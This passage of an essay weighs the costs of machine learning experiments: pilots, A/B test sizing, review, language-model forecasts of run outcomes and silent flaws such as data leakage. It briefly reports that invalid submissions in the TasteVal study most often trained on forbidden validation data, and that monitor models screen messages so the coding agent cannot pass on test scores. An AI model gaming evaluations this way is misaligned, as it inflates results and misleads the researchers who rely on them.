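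This assumes that she learns of a failure only at the end of a task. Steinhardt also considers failures that can appear at any moment. In that case she would compare −ln(1 − *q*)/*T*, which is 0.21 for the easy task and 0.23 for the hard one, so the order reverses. She will have only rough guesses for these probabilities, so when the ratios are this close she can start with either task.

A researcher can save time by looking for a quick way to find out whether a task will work before doing it. For example, Steinhardt would download a few thousand examples and look at some of them before preparing a large dataset. The equivalent for a training run is a pilot, which is the same experiment with a smaller model, less data or less time.

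Suppose a researcher has 100 ideas, of which ten are good, and testing one properly takes a day on an eight-GPU machine, or $576. Testing them all costs $57,600, or $5,760 for each good idea. A five-minute pilot on the same machine costs $2. Suppose that 80 per cent of the good ideas and 20 per cent of the bad ones do well in the pilot. She spends $200 on pilots and gives full runs to eight good ideas and 18 bad ones. The total is $15,176, or about $1,900 for each good idea she finds, but she misses two good ideas. A colleague who could sort the ideas equally well by reading them would cost $5,950 instead of $200.

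Pilots are also a good way to catch obvious flaws. A typing mistake that crashes the code will usually do so in the first five minutes, but a pilot won't show that the full-sized model needs more memory than the machine has.

Steinhardt warns against reading too much into a failed experiment, because it tests only one of what may be many ways to carry out an idea. The failure of the changes that Karpathy's agent discarded is therefore weak evidence against the ideas behind them, unless somebody works out why they failed.

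### When small runs mislead

The savings depend on the pilot predicting the full run. If results at the two sizes were unrelated, and 20 per cent of both the good and the bad ideas did well in the pilot, the researcher would give full runs to two good ideas and 18 bad ones. She would spend $5,860 for each good idea she found, slightly more than without the pilots, and would miss the other eight good ideas.

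Karpathy's result is encouraging because changes that the agent found on a small model also helped a larger one. But he applied them as a group, so the 11 per cent gain does not show that each one helped. The larger model was still small by industry standards. Karpathy expected the leading companies to use the method by testing ideas on small models and moving the most promising ones to larger and larger sizes.

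One clear success from the NanoGPT speedrun is Muon, a method for adjusting a model's internal numbers during training. It first appeared there in a model with 124 million of those numbers, and the developers of the much larger Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 later adopted it. METR nevertheless warns that training such a small model is probably very different from training one at least 800 times as large. It also cites Gundlach and colleagues' finding that the innovations with the biggest efficiency gains are those whose benefits grow with scale. A pilot on a small model may show little or no benefit from such an innovation, so the researcher would drop it.

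Short runs have a similar weakness. *autoresearch* looks for the best model it can train in five minutes, so it may reject a change that slows learning at first but would produce a better model after a day of training.

Running pilots at several sizes lets a researcher see whether the gain grows or shrinks. Three pilots at $2, $4 and $8 would cost $14 in total, compared with $576 for the full run. The rules of nanochat's leaderboard for the fastest training encourage this kind of check. According to Mintlify, a change must be principled enough to work for models of different depths, and contributors should not tune it for just one.

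### Many small tests or a few large ones

A researcher with a fixed budget can test a few ideas thoroughly or many ideas roughly. In *A/B Testing with Fat Tails*, Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2020) show that the better choice depends on whether most of the gain comes from typical ideas or from rare, very large successes. They studied A/B tests, in which a company shows two versions of a product to randomly chosen groups of users and compares the results. The company has to divide a limited number of users among its ideas.

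If a test has *n* users, the measured gain is the true gain plus noise with a standard deviation of σ/√*n*. A small test has little value when all ideas have small effects, because the noise hides the effect and the company will probably make the same decision as it would have without the test. If a few ideas have enormous effects, though, even a small test can detect them.

The mathematics uses a number α, the tail exponent, which describes how rare large effects are. For large *x*, the chance that an idea's effect exceeds *x* is roughly proportional to *x*^(−α), so a small α means that huge effects are relatively common, which statisticians call a fat tail. An earlier version of the paper, Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2018), in *A/B Testing*, includes a simple derivation. Suppose the company adopts an idea only if its measured gain is at least five standard errors above the average. It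 will almost certainly catch every idea whose true gain is more than seven. The value of those ideas is proportional to

∫ *x* · *x*^(−α−1) d*x*, from 7σ/√*n* to infinity,

which is in turn proportional to *n*^((α−1)/2).

If α is 2, the value of a test grows with √*n*. Splitting one test's users among four ideas makes each test worth half as much as the original, so the four together are worth twice as much. If α is 5, the value grows with *n*², so each of the four tests is worth a sixteenth of the original and together they are worth a quarter. If α is 3, splitting the users makes no difference. When users are scarce, the company should therefore run many small tests if α is below 3 and a few large ones if it is above 3. Once a test has enough users, each additional user adds less value, whatever α is.

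The 2018 version estimates α from almost 1,500 tests on Microsoft's Bing. For the share of searches in which users found what they were looking for, α was about 1.15. The average test had about 20 million users, but a test with one million would have captured 75 per cent of the value. Spreading the same users over 20 per cent more ideas would have increased the total gain by about 18 per cent. But for two measures of users' long-term engagement, α was around 4, so Microsoft would need large tests for those.

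Some areas of Bing screened ideas before A/B testing them, and about 20 per cent failed the screening. Azevedo and colleagues found that the screening seemed to predict test results poorly, although they call this analysis preliminary. They conclude that Bing could drop the screening and test the extra ideas.

The argument for small tests holds only if there are more ideas to test that are about as good as the current ones, and if the large effects are real. Azevedo and colleagues removed any test that showed signs of a malfunction, because a few spurious results can make very large effects look more common than they are. A machine learning researcher searching for huge gains faces the same danger, since a model that was accidentally exposed to the test answers will look like a huge success.

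It is unclear which case machine learning belongs to. In the speedrun, the 77 records made training about 31 times faster, an average of 4.6 per cent each, although one change brought 30 per cent. METR attributes most of the total to shallow or moderately deep ideas, which suggests many ordinary gains mattered more than a few extraordinary ones. But the official history contains only successes, and nobody can estimate α without the failures. Karpathy's 20 changes averaged about 0.6 per cent each on the larger model. He made a useful gain by collecting many small improvements, the kind that small tests are most likely to miss.

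### Who reads all the plans?

*autoresearch* can run 12 experiments an hour. If each needed a half-hour review, six people would have to be reviewing around the clock, which would take a staff of about 25 working forty hours a week. If a colleague can't review a plan until the next day, the agent could run more than 200 experiments in the meantime.

A language model can read code much faster and more cheaply than a person can. Karpathy's training code has 630 lines, or perhaps 8,000 tokens (the word fragments AI companies charge by). At an assumed $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written, reading the code and writing a 2,000-token report costs about 9 cents. If all the flaws are visible and the model finds half of them, as the colleague did, the review pays for itself when the run costs more than 60 cents, or 12 minutes on a GPU. For a five-minute run, the review costs more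 than it saves.

The model's fee is only a small part of the cost if a person has to deal with its warnings. Suppose it also flags one sound design in five. Out of 100 designs, it then flags 15 flawed ones and 14 sound ones. If a person spends ten minutes on each warning, that adds about $5.75 per design, or 64 times the model's fee. Checking the warnings for 700 experiments would take 34 hours, nearly half of it spent on sound designs. Running the experiment for 25 cents is a cheaper way to settle a warning about a possible crash, but someone may have to read the code to settle one about a silent flaw.

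Some evidence suggests that agents can find flaws that people miss. Station, one of the four agents with a speedrun record, discovered that the compiled code had been ignoring one of the settings, a bug that contributors had overlooked for months. METR notes that nobody knows how much compute the agents used, how many attempts failed, or how much people directed them, so it is hard to estimate from this discovery what resources such a review normally requires.

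Karpathy's program limits how much people have to read. The agent can edit only one file, which he says keeps its changes reviewable, and it saves the successful ones. At half an hour per change, a researcher who reads only the 20 changes it kept needs ten hours, instead of 350 for all 700. But she would not see the 680 it discarded, some of which may be good ideas that failed because of a mistake in the code.

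## How well results can be predicted without running the experiment

Karpathy's agent ran about 700 experiments to find 20 useful changes. If someone could have picked out those 20 by reading the proposals, skipping the other runs would have saved only about $170 of computing, because each run cost 25 cents. The same skill would save far more for a group whose runs cost hundreds or thousands of dollars. Several teams have recently measured how well language models can pick out useful changes from proposals.

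### Forecasts for 288 ideas

In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Ayush Bansal and colleagues started with working programs for eight old machine learning competitions, with tasks such as spotting toxic comments and estimating taxi fares. For each task, three language models each proposed four changes to the starting program, then two further changes to each of the four resulting programs, for a total of 288 ideas. Each model wrote and ran the code for its own ideas.

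Five models then forecast the new score. Each received the task, the current program and its score, the idea, and the exact code changes. The researchers dropped 19 ideas because the run failed or a model gave no usable forecast, and compared forecasts with results for the other 269.

A change of 0.01 may be large on one task and small on another, so they expressed every change in units of σ, the standard deviation of the real changes on that task. Their main measure was R², the share of the variation in the forecasts that the real outcomes account for. R² is 1 if the forecasts plotted against the outcomes fall exactly on a straight line, and 0 if the two are unrelated.

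| Model | R² | Slope of forecast against outcome | Right direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 82% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 78% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 0.56 | 76% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 72% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 69% |

Forecast accuracy depended heavily on the task. Opus 5.5's forecasts had an R² of 0.94 for toxic comments but only 0.39 for recognising dog breeds. One dog-breed experiment penalised large internal numbers ten times more strongly in part of the program. Opus 5.5 forecast that the score would fall by 1.29σ, but it rose by 1.00σ.

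Each idea was tested only once, so some of the variation in results is random and no forecaster could have predicted it. This keeps the highest achievable R² on these tasks below 1, but nobody knows how far below.

### What an R² of 0.49 is worth

A researcher with many ideas and enough money for one run can use the forecasts to choose which idea to test. Bansal and colleagues point out that, under a simple assumption, the idea with the highest forecast achieves on average √R² times the best idea's gain.

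If forecasts and real gains follow a joint normal distribution, the two-variable version of the bell curve, with correlation ρ = √R², then an idea whose forecast is *z* standard deviations above the mean will, on average, gain ρ*z*σ more than the average idea, where σ is the standard deviation of real gains. Among twenty ideas, the highest forecast is on average about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, the same figure as for the twenty spam filters, so the idea with that forecast should beat the average idea by about 1.87ρσ. The idea with the largest real gain beats the average by about 1.87σ. Choosing by forecast therefore yields a fraction ρ of the improvement over the average that choosing the best idea would, however many ideas there are.

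For Opus 5.5, ρ is 0.7, so running only the experiment chosen using its forecasts would give about 70 per cent of the gain from running every experiment and measuring the results perfectly. Using Kimi K3's forecasts would give 36 per cent.

Both gains are relative to the average idea, which may itself lower the score. If the average idea lowers it by 1σ, the best of twenty would raise it by 0.87σ and Opus 5.5's choice would raise it by 0.31σ, 36 per cent as much. Kimi K3's choice would lower it by about 0.33σ.

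The slopes in the table are all below 1. Bansal and colleagues conclude that every model underestimates large changes, and when an idea changed the score by 2σ, Opus 5.5 had indeed forecast only about 1.2σ on average. But an uncertain forecaster should make forecasts less extreme than the outcomes. If ideas with a forecast gain of 1σ gained 1σ on average, the slope would equal R², which is 0.49 for Opus 5.5. Its slope is 0.61, so ideas it expected to change the score by 1σ changed it by about 0.49/0.61, or 0.8σ, on average. For Kimi K3 the figure is about 0.6σ. Someone deciding whether a forecast gain justifies a run should therefore scale the forecast down, even though the models were too cautious about the changes that turned out to be large.

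### Ideas that were meant to fail

Bansal and colleagues wanted some ideas to improve the score and others to worsen it, so they requested half of the 288 ideas as changes that would make it worse. These had to be changes that a competent researcher might propose in good faith but that would probably not work. Nothing in the proposals showed which ones were meant to fail. A researcher choosing among her own ideas doesn't face such a mixture, because she hopes all of them will help.

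Mixing ideas meant to improve the score with ideas meant to worsen it probably made forecasting easier. Averaged over the three models that wrote the ideas, those meant to improve the score did so 67 per cent of the time, and those meant to worsen it improved it 19 per cent of the time. Someone who knew only an idea's purpose could therefore have correctly predicted whether it would improve the score about 74 per cent of the time, more often than GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3 did. The forecasting models were not given the purpose, but it may often have been clear from the proposal.

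An invented example shows how much this could matter for R². Suppose the overall variance of the outcomes is 1 and the two kinds of idea average +0.5 and −0.5, so that the difference between the kinds accounts for 0.25 of the variance. If a forecaster with an R² of 0.49 recognises the two kinds perfectly, 0.25 of that R² comes from telling them apart and 0.24 from predicting differences within each kind. The variance within each kind is 0.75, so R² among ideas of one kind is 0.24/0.75, or 0.32. Choosing among those ideas by forecast would then capture 57 per cent of the best idea's gain instead of 70.

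The models were also unreliable judges of their own proposals. Fable 5.1's attempts at improvement succeeded 88 per cent of the time, but Kimi K3's only 52 per cent. However, models did not favour their own ideas in numerical forecasts.

Which model wrote the code made little difference. In a separate test, Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3 each implemented the same 66 ideas, and for 58 of them the two results were within 0.25σ of each other. This suggests that a precise description mostly determines the result, which helps anyone who wants a forecast before the code is written. The three strongest models forecast somewhat less accurately from the description alone, although most of the differences were small enough to be chance.

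The program stopped each of these experiments after 15 minutes at most, so none cost more than about 63 cents of GPU time. When an experiment costs that little to run, it is hardly worth paying for a forecast of its result.

### Choosing the better of two programs

To choose which of two programs to run, a forecaster may only need to predict which is better, without estimating a score. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, collected 895 programs that AI agents had written for 26 competition tasks. They paired programs for the same task, removed pairs with no clear winner, and asked language models to name the better program in each of the remaining 18,438 pairs.

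DeepSeek-V3.2, with its reasoning mode on, was right 61.5 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.1 was right 58.8 per cent of the time. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time, and always choosing the more complicated program was right 50.8 per cent of the time.

Part of the improvement came from giving the forecaster a short written report on the data, which might include, for example, a warning that only 8.5 per cent of the examples belonged to one of the two classes. In a further test on the full set of pairs, DeepSeek's accuracy was 56.7 per cent with the programs alone and 61.3 per cent with the report. When the researchers attached reports that did not belong to the task, as a control, accuracy was 56.8 per cent, so the gain came from the relevant facts and not from the extra text.

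Reading the programs identified the one with the better test score in 61.5 per cent of pairs, and running them to compare validation scores did so in only 72.2 per cent. Reading therefore gave about half the advantage over guessing that running gave (11.5 points compared with 22.2), and it took seconds instead of hours.

The normal model gives a way to compare this figure with an R². A forecaster whose forecasts have correlation ρ with the outcomes picks the better of two randomly chosen ideas with probability

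1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π.

An accuracy of 61.5 per cent corresponds to a ρ of about 0.35 and an R² of about 0.125, close to Kimi K3's. Opus 5.5's ρ of 0.7 would correspond to an accuracy of about 75 per cent. The comparison is rough, because the tasks and kinds of idea differ, but it suggests that the best models of late 2026 forecast much better than the models Zheng and colleagues tested.

Choosing from a longer list is harder. DeepSeek picked the best of five programs 31.1 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for random guessing.

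Zheng and colleagues also built ForeAgent, an agent that uses these forecasts. To improve a program, it writes ten new versions, compares them in pairs without running them, and discards a version only if its confidence in the comparison is at least 0.7. It then runs the highest-ranked version and works from the real result. On five scientific tasks, ForeAgent reached its best performance in a sixth of the time an ordinary agent needed. It explored 3.2 times as many programs, and the share of human competitors it beat was 6 per cent higher. A wrong forecast can make ForeAgent discard a good program, but it doesn't accept any program on a predicted score alone.

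It is unclear whether people predict results better than language models do. Zheng and colleagues examine one case in which human judges preferred a large neural network, while the language model correctly chose a simpler method because the task had too few examples to train the network well. One case proves little, but it is consistent with the experience at Bing, where screening ideas before A/B tests seemed to predict their results poorly. Bansal and colleagues note that for research ideas in general, such as those in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, the best forecasts come from models trained on the outcomes of past experiments.

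### Learning from earlier runs

A forecaster can also predict results by reading the records of past experiments, without further training. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) assembled 2,653 experiments from nine research settings. Most settings involved training small language models, and the others included making a finished model run faster. The experiments took about 172,000 H100-hours, an average of 65 hours each, or $162 at $2.50 an hour. They are therefore much closer than the competition tasks to the kind of run worth forecasting.

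Wang and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5 to predict the gain from experiments whose results it had not seen, with and without records of earlier experiments in its instructions. They used Spearman correlation to compare its ranking of the experiments with the true ranking. A score of 1 means the two orders match, and 0 means they are unrelated. Across five settings, including records from the same setting raised the average correlation from 0.51 to 0.77.

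The records mattered more than the amount of reasoning. In one setting, Opus 5 scored 0.89 with the records at its lowest reasoning effort, but never above 0.65 without them, however long it reasoned. In a later test of 13 language models, the worst model with the records (0.64) did slightly better than the best without them (0.62).

Records from other settings also helped, but less, raising the average correlation from 0.63 to 0.73 across five ways of training small language models. They can mislead a forecaster who copies them too literally. Wang and colleagues tested a simple statistical method that predicts an experiment's gain from those of the most similar past experiments. For a variant of Muon, the training method from the speedrun, it forecast an improvement of 0.018 bits per byte because similar changes had helped elsewhere. But the program being modified, nanochat, already used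 Muon, and the change worsened the score by 0.036. Opus 5 forecast that the score would worsen by 0.035 without seeing any records.

The most expensive setting used reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, to improve a model's ability to write code. Each experiment took about 407 GPU-hours, or $1,018, so a researcher who has 16 proposals and runs only the three with the highest forecasts spends about $3,050 instead of $16,300. When the forecasts used 34 earlier experiments, the best of the three scored 0.83 percentage points below the best of all 16, on average. The shortfall was 2.20 points when the forecasts didn't use those experiments, and 4.16 when the three proposals were chosen at random. Whether saving $13,200 is worth losing 0.83 points depends on what the model is for.

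The 34 earlier experiments cost about $34,600 to run, so nobody would run them just to improve the forecasts. But a group that has already run them can reuse the results for almost nothing, provided it kept those of the failures as well as the successes.

### *TasteVal* and the value of thinking between runs

Forecasting results is only one part of choosing experiments well. *TasteVal* measures the whole skill by giving an AI system a research problem and limited computing power, then seeing how far it gets.

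The test divides the work between two agents so that skill at coding doesn't affect the result. The Researcher, the model under test, describes an experiment in words and never writes or sees the code. The Coder, always Claude Opus 4.8, implements the experiment, runs it on one H100 and reports the results. The Researcher then designs the next experiment. It sees validation scores but not test scores, and has 40 hours of GPU time to use within 120 hours. Other language models check the messages in both directions, for instance to stop the Coder from passing on test scores.

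Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two on each of the eight tasks. The best expert attempt on each task was the standard for comparison. A model's compute multiplier is that expert's computing time divided by the model's computing time to reach the same score. If the expert needed 40 hours and the model 20, the multiplier is 2. The best model, Opus 5.5, averaged 2.30, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.15 to 4.37.

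The experts were better than Fable 5.1 in one respect, judging whether a small gain was real. The strongest of them used their first experiment to measure how much results varied between repeated runs, and later ignored any gain smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different seed, so it had no good way to tell a small improvement from luck.

In a separate forecasting test, the researchers used 1,173 experiments from 120 of these attempts, on four tasks. A model read the description of an experiment and the earlier experiments in the same attempt with their scores, then forecast the new validation score. They divided the forecast's error by the average change in score between consecutive experiments up to that point. If scores had changed by 2 points on average, a forecast that missed by 1 point had a scaled error of 0.5. They capped each scaled error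 at 2 so that a few very inaccurate forecasts would not dominate the results.

Always repeating the last score gives an average error of 0.608, and repeating the best score so far gives 0.561. Seed noise prevents any forecaster from reaching zero. The researchers repeated 24 experiments nine times each and estimated that even someone who knew every experiment's true average would have an error of 0.211. The latest models have covered about half the distance from 0.608 to 0.211, which puts their error near 0.41. If the trend since 2024 continued, models would cover 90 per cent of that distance around October 2030.

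The real limit is somewhat higher than 0.211 because the Coder can turn one description into several slightly different, correct programs, and the repeated runs did not include this variation.

If forecasting results makes some runs unnecessary, a model that thinks longer before each experiment should need less compute. *TasteVal* tested this by making Opus 5.0 write at least 200,000 tokens between experiments, unless the current experiment finished first. The model began writing down numerical forecasts and listing the results that would make it stop an experiment early. It used compute 1.38 times as efficiently, but the 95 per cent interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no gain. The total cost rose by 53 per cent.

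Even if the gain is real, it would not pay for itself on a single GPU. An efficiency of 1.38 cuts 40 hours to 29, which saves $27.50 at $2.50 an hour, while *TasteVal*'s figures imply that the extra thinking cost very roughly $140 per attempt. If the efficiency gain stayed the same, the extra thinking would break even at about five GPUs per experiment and save far more than it cost at hundreds.

*TasteVal* is also the source of the earlier prices of $2.50 for an hour on an H100 and $119 for an hour of an expert's time. At those prices, an expert's attempt cost $9,123 on average, and an attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282, including the fees for all the language models involved. Forty hours of GPU time account for $100 of each figure, so when experts direct experiments of this size, almost all of the money goes to the experts.

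These tasks have a quick, trustworthy score, which much research lacks. On four of them, the researchers withheld the validation data, the scores and the scoring method. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057, though with only four tasks neither fall is statistically significant. Both models made up their own tests to replace the missing scores. Opus 4.5 took its tests mostly from its training data, and they often predicted the real test score badly. A five-minute run is much less informative when its result is a poor predictor of the real score.

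### A gate that decides what to run

Forecasts vary in reliability, so an agent can accept those that are probably right and run the experiment when the forecast is doubtful. In *MLE-World*, Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026) built an agent that chooses between the two based on confidence in the forecast.

MLE-World was made by training a small language model of four billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) on about 497,000 programs and the output each had produced. Given a new program, a summary of the data and the time limit, the model predicts whether the program will finish or crash, what it will print and what score it will report. More than half of the training programs had crashed, so the model had plenty of failures to learn from.

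The model's predicted output matched the real output for 77.9 per cent of 1,700 programs it had not seen, compared with 41.1 per cent for the best of the much larger general-purpose models. MLE-World predicted the score to within 5 per cent in 78.1 per cent of cases.

The test programs were new, but they came from the same 17 tasks as the training programs, which made their scores much easier to predict. Guessing the usual score for each task, without knowing anything about the program, would have been within 5 per cent in 55.2 per cent of cases. On three tasks that were not in the training data, MLE-World's output was right only 53.3 per cent of the time, compared with 42.1 per cent for the best large model. MLE-World is therefore most useful to a group that works on the same problems for a long time and keeps its logs.

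It is also most accurate on programs where prediction saves the least computing time. It recognised every program with a syntax error, a mistake in the code's grammar that usually stops the program at once. It did worst on programs that ran until they hit the time limit, predicting their output correctly in only 46.1 per cent of cases.

The break-even rule suggests how the gate should work. Suppose that a run takes *t* seconds, that the forecast is right with probability *q*, and that acting on a wrong forecast wastes *e* seconds. The run is worthwhile when *t* < (1 − *q*)*e*, or

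*q* < 1 − *t*/*e*.

An agent should need less confidence in its forecast to skip a long run than a short one. If a wrong forecast wastes 230 seconds, the agent should run a 115-second program when its confidence is below 0.50, and a three-second program when its confidence is below about 0.99.

Ko and colleagues found their thresholds by trial instead of from a formula, but the thresholds follow the same pattern. When MLE-World predicts that a program will finish normally, the threshold is 0.50. Such programs take a median of 115 seconds. When it predicts a crash, the threshold is 0.56 or 0.83, depending on how the agent searches for better programs. These programs take a median of three seconds, and running one produces the exact error message, which helps the agent fix the program. With the 0.83 threshold, the agent runs a program predicted to crash with 70 per cent confidence, but skips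 one predicted to finish normally with the same confidence. It also skips a program predicted to crash with 90 per cent confidence.

Tests on the 1,700 programs show why the difference makes sense. For programs expected to finish, lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.50 raised the error rate from 15.5 to 17.8 per cent and the share of running time skipped from 67.7 to 99.6 per cent. That would save about an hour per 100 programs if each took the median time. For programs expected to crash, lowering the threshold from 0.83 to 0.56 raised the error rate more, from 15.0 to 19.9 per cent, and would save only about a minute and a half per 100 programs.

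Skipping 99.6 per cent of the long runs would leave the agent with almost no real scores, so it also runs any program whose forecast score is better than all earlier ones, however confident the forecast is. Such a program might become its final answer, and a real score for any other program is less likely to affect what the agent submits. The agent never runs a program that MLE-World expects to exceed the time limit.

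In twelve-hour trials, an ordinary agent spent 9.94 hours running programs and finished, on average, ahead of 45.4 per cent of the human competitors. The best agent with a gate spent 5.68 hours running programs and finished ahead of 55.4 per cent. Some of that improvement came because the agent also used MLE-World's forecasts to choose among several programs at each step. The gate itself cut running time by 30 to 40 per cent, with no clear effect on quality.

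Skipping runs at random would also save time, so Ko and colleagues compared it with skipping based on confidence. Final results were similar, but the agent needed 5.54 hours of running when it skipped at random and 4.49 hours when it used confidence. The exact thresholds are less certain, because the researchers tried only three pairs of values, in three-hour trials with one seed per task. One version of the agent averaged 20.9 with one pair and 47.2 with another, and luck probably explains much of the difference.

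### A correct forecast of a meaningless score

All of these studies grade a forecast against the score the run produced, so they address only whether the score will go up. They don't address the reviewer's other question, whether the result would mean anything.

In the spam-filter example with the accidentally doubled training, a forecaster who read the code carefully would correctly predict a gain. A better forecaster would be more certain of the gain but no more likely to mention that the comparison was unfair.

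Ko and colleagues go slightly beyond predicting scores by asking the forecasting model to give no score if a program evaluates on its training data or computes the wrong measure. But their accuracy figure for scores covers only programs with a valid number to predict, so it doesn't measure how often the forecasting model notices such faults. In *TasteVal*, the most common violation among invalid submissions was training on the validation data, which every task forbids. This can raise the validation score without improving the trained model, and a forecaster who predicted the inflated score would be counted as accurate.

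One of the most accurate forecasts that Bansal and colleagues print is for a change that leaks the answer. The task, from an old competition, is to predict which requests for a free pizza on an internet forum will succeed. Fable 5.1 proposed adding a column that records whether the username of the person who gave the pizza is known. Opus 5.5 forecast a gain of 2.96σ, and the real gain was 2.75σ. Kimi K3 forecast a loss of 0.54σ, which counted against it. A request has a giver only if it succeeded, so the column reveals the outcome. The competition's data included this information, so using it raised the score, but it wouldn't be available when predicting whether a new request will succeed.

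## Flaws that do not show in the results

The pizza column raised the score by 2.75σ. A good idea could have raised it as much, so someone who saw only the score would have had no reason to suspect a leak. Other flaws produce scores that nobody would believe, and many fall in between, so it helps to measure how clearly a flaw shows in the score.

### Measuring visibility

A flaw is visible to the extent that the results would probably look different without it. A likelihood ratio measures this by dividing the probability of the results if the design has the flaw by their probability if the design is sound. By Bayes' rule, a ratio far above 1 exposes the flaw, while a ratio close to 1 leaves the researcher about as unsure as before. The break-even rule's two categories, visible and silent, are the ends of this scale.

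Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that the spam-filter script has a bug that marks every message as spam. Half the test messages are spam, so with the bug the filter would score 50 per cent. Without the bug, it might score that badly once in a thousand runs. A score of 50 per cent is therefore about 1,000 times as likely with the bug as without it. If the run produces that score, the odds of the bug rise from 3:7 to about 429:1, a probability of 99.8 per cent.

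Now suppose there is a 30 per cent chance of a different flaw, which is that some of the test messages are also in the training data. These duplicates would add one point to the score. Nobody has tried the new filter before, so she knows only that it would score about 81 without them, with a standard deviation of 3. The run produces 82.5. The probability of a score between 82 and 83 is 13.1 per cent with the duplicates and 11.7 per cent without them. The ratio is 1.12, so the chance of this flaw rises from 30 per cent to 32.

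In general, if the scores of sound designs follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation τ, and the flaw adds *b*, the ratio for a score of *x* is

exp[*b*(*x* − μ − *b*/2)/τ²].

τ measures how unsure she is about what a sound design would score. It is much larger than the seed noise, and running more seeds does not reduce it. If she had known a sound design's score to within half a point (τ = 0.5), the ratio for the same result would have been about 55, and the chance of a flaw would have risen to 96 per cent. A good outcome forecast can reduce τ, but only if the forecaster has a sound design in mind.

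### Six silent flaws

**Leakage.** *On the Evaluation Protocol of Gesture Recognition for UAV-based Rescue Operation* (2026) criticises a test of a system that recognises people's gestures from a drone. The same people appeared in the training and test data, so the score does not show how well the system would recognise a stranger's gestures. Leakage of this kind causes no error message and may show only as unusually high accuracy. A reviewer can spot it in the plan, if the plan explains how the researchers will divide the data, or in the code, by checking whether the program divides the data by person or by image. Duplicates in the data files appear in neither the plan nor the code, so finding them requires searching the data.

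A comparison is unfair if the researcher tunes the new method but not the baseline, which is the existing method it has to beat. Suppose that choosing the right learning rate raises either spam filter's score by two points. If the researcher tries twenty rates for the new filter and leaves the old one on its default, the new filter gains a two-point lead from tuning alone. A reviewer can spot this in the plan only if it specifies how much tuning each filter will get. The code may show a search for one filter and a fixed setting for the other, but it won't show any earlier tuning done by hand.

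**The metric may not fit the question.** On 1,000 test messages, the old spam filter makes 50 mistakes and the new one makes 40, so accuracy rises from 95 to 96 per cent. But the old filter puts five genuine messages in the spam folder and the new one puts 20 there, so the new filter is worse for someone who worries about losing real mail. Someone reading the plan is best placed to notice this, because the plan states both the question and the metric. Roth (2026) found in *Which Leakage Types Matter?* that changing the metric changed the ranking of models on 31 per cent of datasets.

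In a **confounded comparison**, something besides the intended change differs, like the accidentally doubled training. The plan would not mention the doubling, because nobody intended it, but a reader of the code could find it by comparing the old script with the new one. If the researcher deliberately gives the new method a larger model, the plan will probably mention it.

**A faulty test set.** If the test set's answer key is wrong, a filter loses points for correct answers. Somebody has to look at the test items to find the fault, because the plan only names the test set and the code only loads it.

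**The code may not do what the plan says.** *scicode-lint* (2026), which describes a tool for finding such mistakes, calls errors that produce plausible but wrong results the most dangerous kind in scientific code. It cites a 1997 study by Hatton in which independent programs for the same calculations gradually diverged, until they agreed to only one significant figure instead of six. Finding these errors requires reading the code and can still take months, as it did with the ignored setting in the NanoGPT speedrun.

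### How common leakage is, and how much it matters

The best-known count of leakage comes from Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who collected reviews from fields that had adopted machine learning. Their paper *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (2023) reports leakage in 294 papers across 17 fields. The 2022 preprint, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, gave 329, and both figures still circulate. By May 2024, the running list on their website, which has the same title as the preprint, had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields.

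These counts cover only known cases, so they do not give the chance that a new experiment has a leak. AI Snake Oil's *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle* calls the total of about 650 probably a vast underestimate, because systematic searches in many fields find leakage in most of the studies sampled. *scicode-lint* cites a review of brain-scan research in which 45 per cent of the studies used procedures consistent with leakage.

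Some leaks barely affect the score. Roth measured their effect by running the same analysis with and without a leak on up to 2,047 tabular datasets. The score was the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1.

| Leak | Average change in AUC |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the data before setting the test data aside | 0.005 or less |
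| Choosing among models by their test scores | +0.040 |
| Reporting the best of ten seeds | +0.045 |

Textbooks warn most about rescaling, which made almost no difference. Choosing by test score inflated the result on 92 per cent of datasets. Reporting the best seed mattered mainly for small datasets, and its effect disappeared by 5,000 rows.

Roth could see these effects because every run with a leak had a matching run without it. A researcher who makes only the leaky run would have to know the leak-free AUC to within a few hundredths to notice the problem. Leaks between past and future are even harder to see. If she shuffles records from several years before splitting them into training and test sets, the model can learn from later records to predict earlier ones, which raises its test score. On 14 datasets with real dates, this added 0.023 to the AUC on average.

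### Two benchmark audits

A faulty test set can mislead the many groups that share it. SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether a model can repair software. Each problem comes from a real bug report or feature request in one of twelve open-source projects. The model receives the report or request along with the unrepaired code, and writes a change. It succeeds if the changed program passes hidden tests, including some that the programmers supplied with the original repair.

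Some of those tests rejected correct repairs. In 2024 OpenAI therefore had software engineers review 1,699 problems, with three of them reviewing each one independently, and published the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified. This came to about 5,100 reviews, a much more thorough check of the design than most experiments get.

AI companies used the benchmark for the next year and a half, and the scores looked plausible. The best score rose from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in the last six months of that period. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports the company's investigation into whether the models or the tests caused the remaining failures.

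The auditors chose 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each problem, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. At least 82 of the problems (59.4 per cent) had serious faults in the tests or the description.

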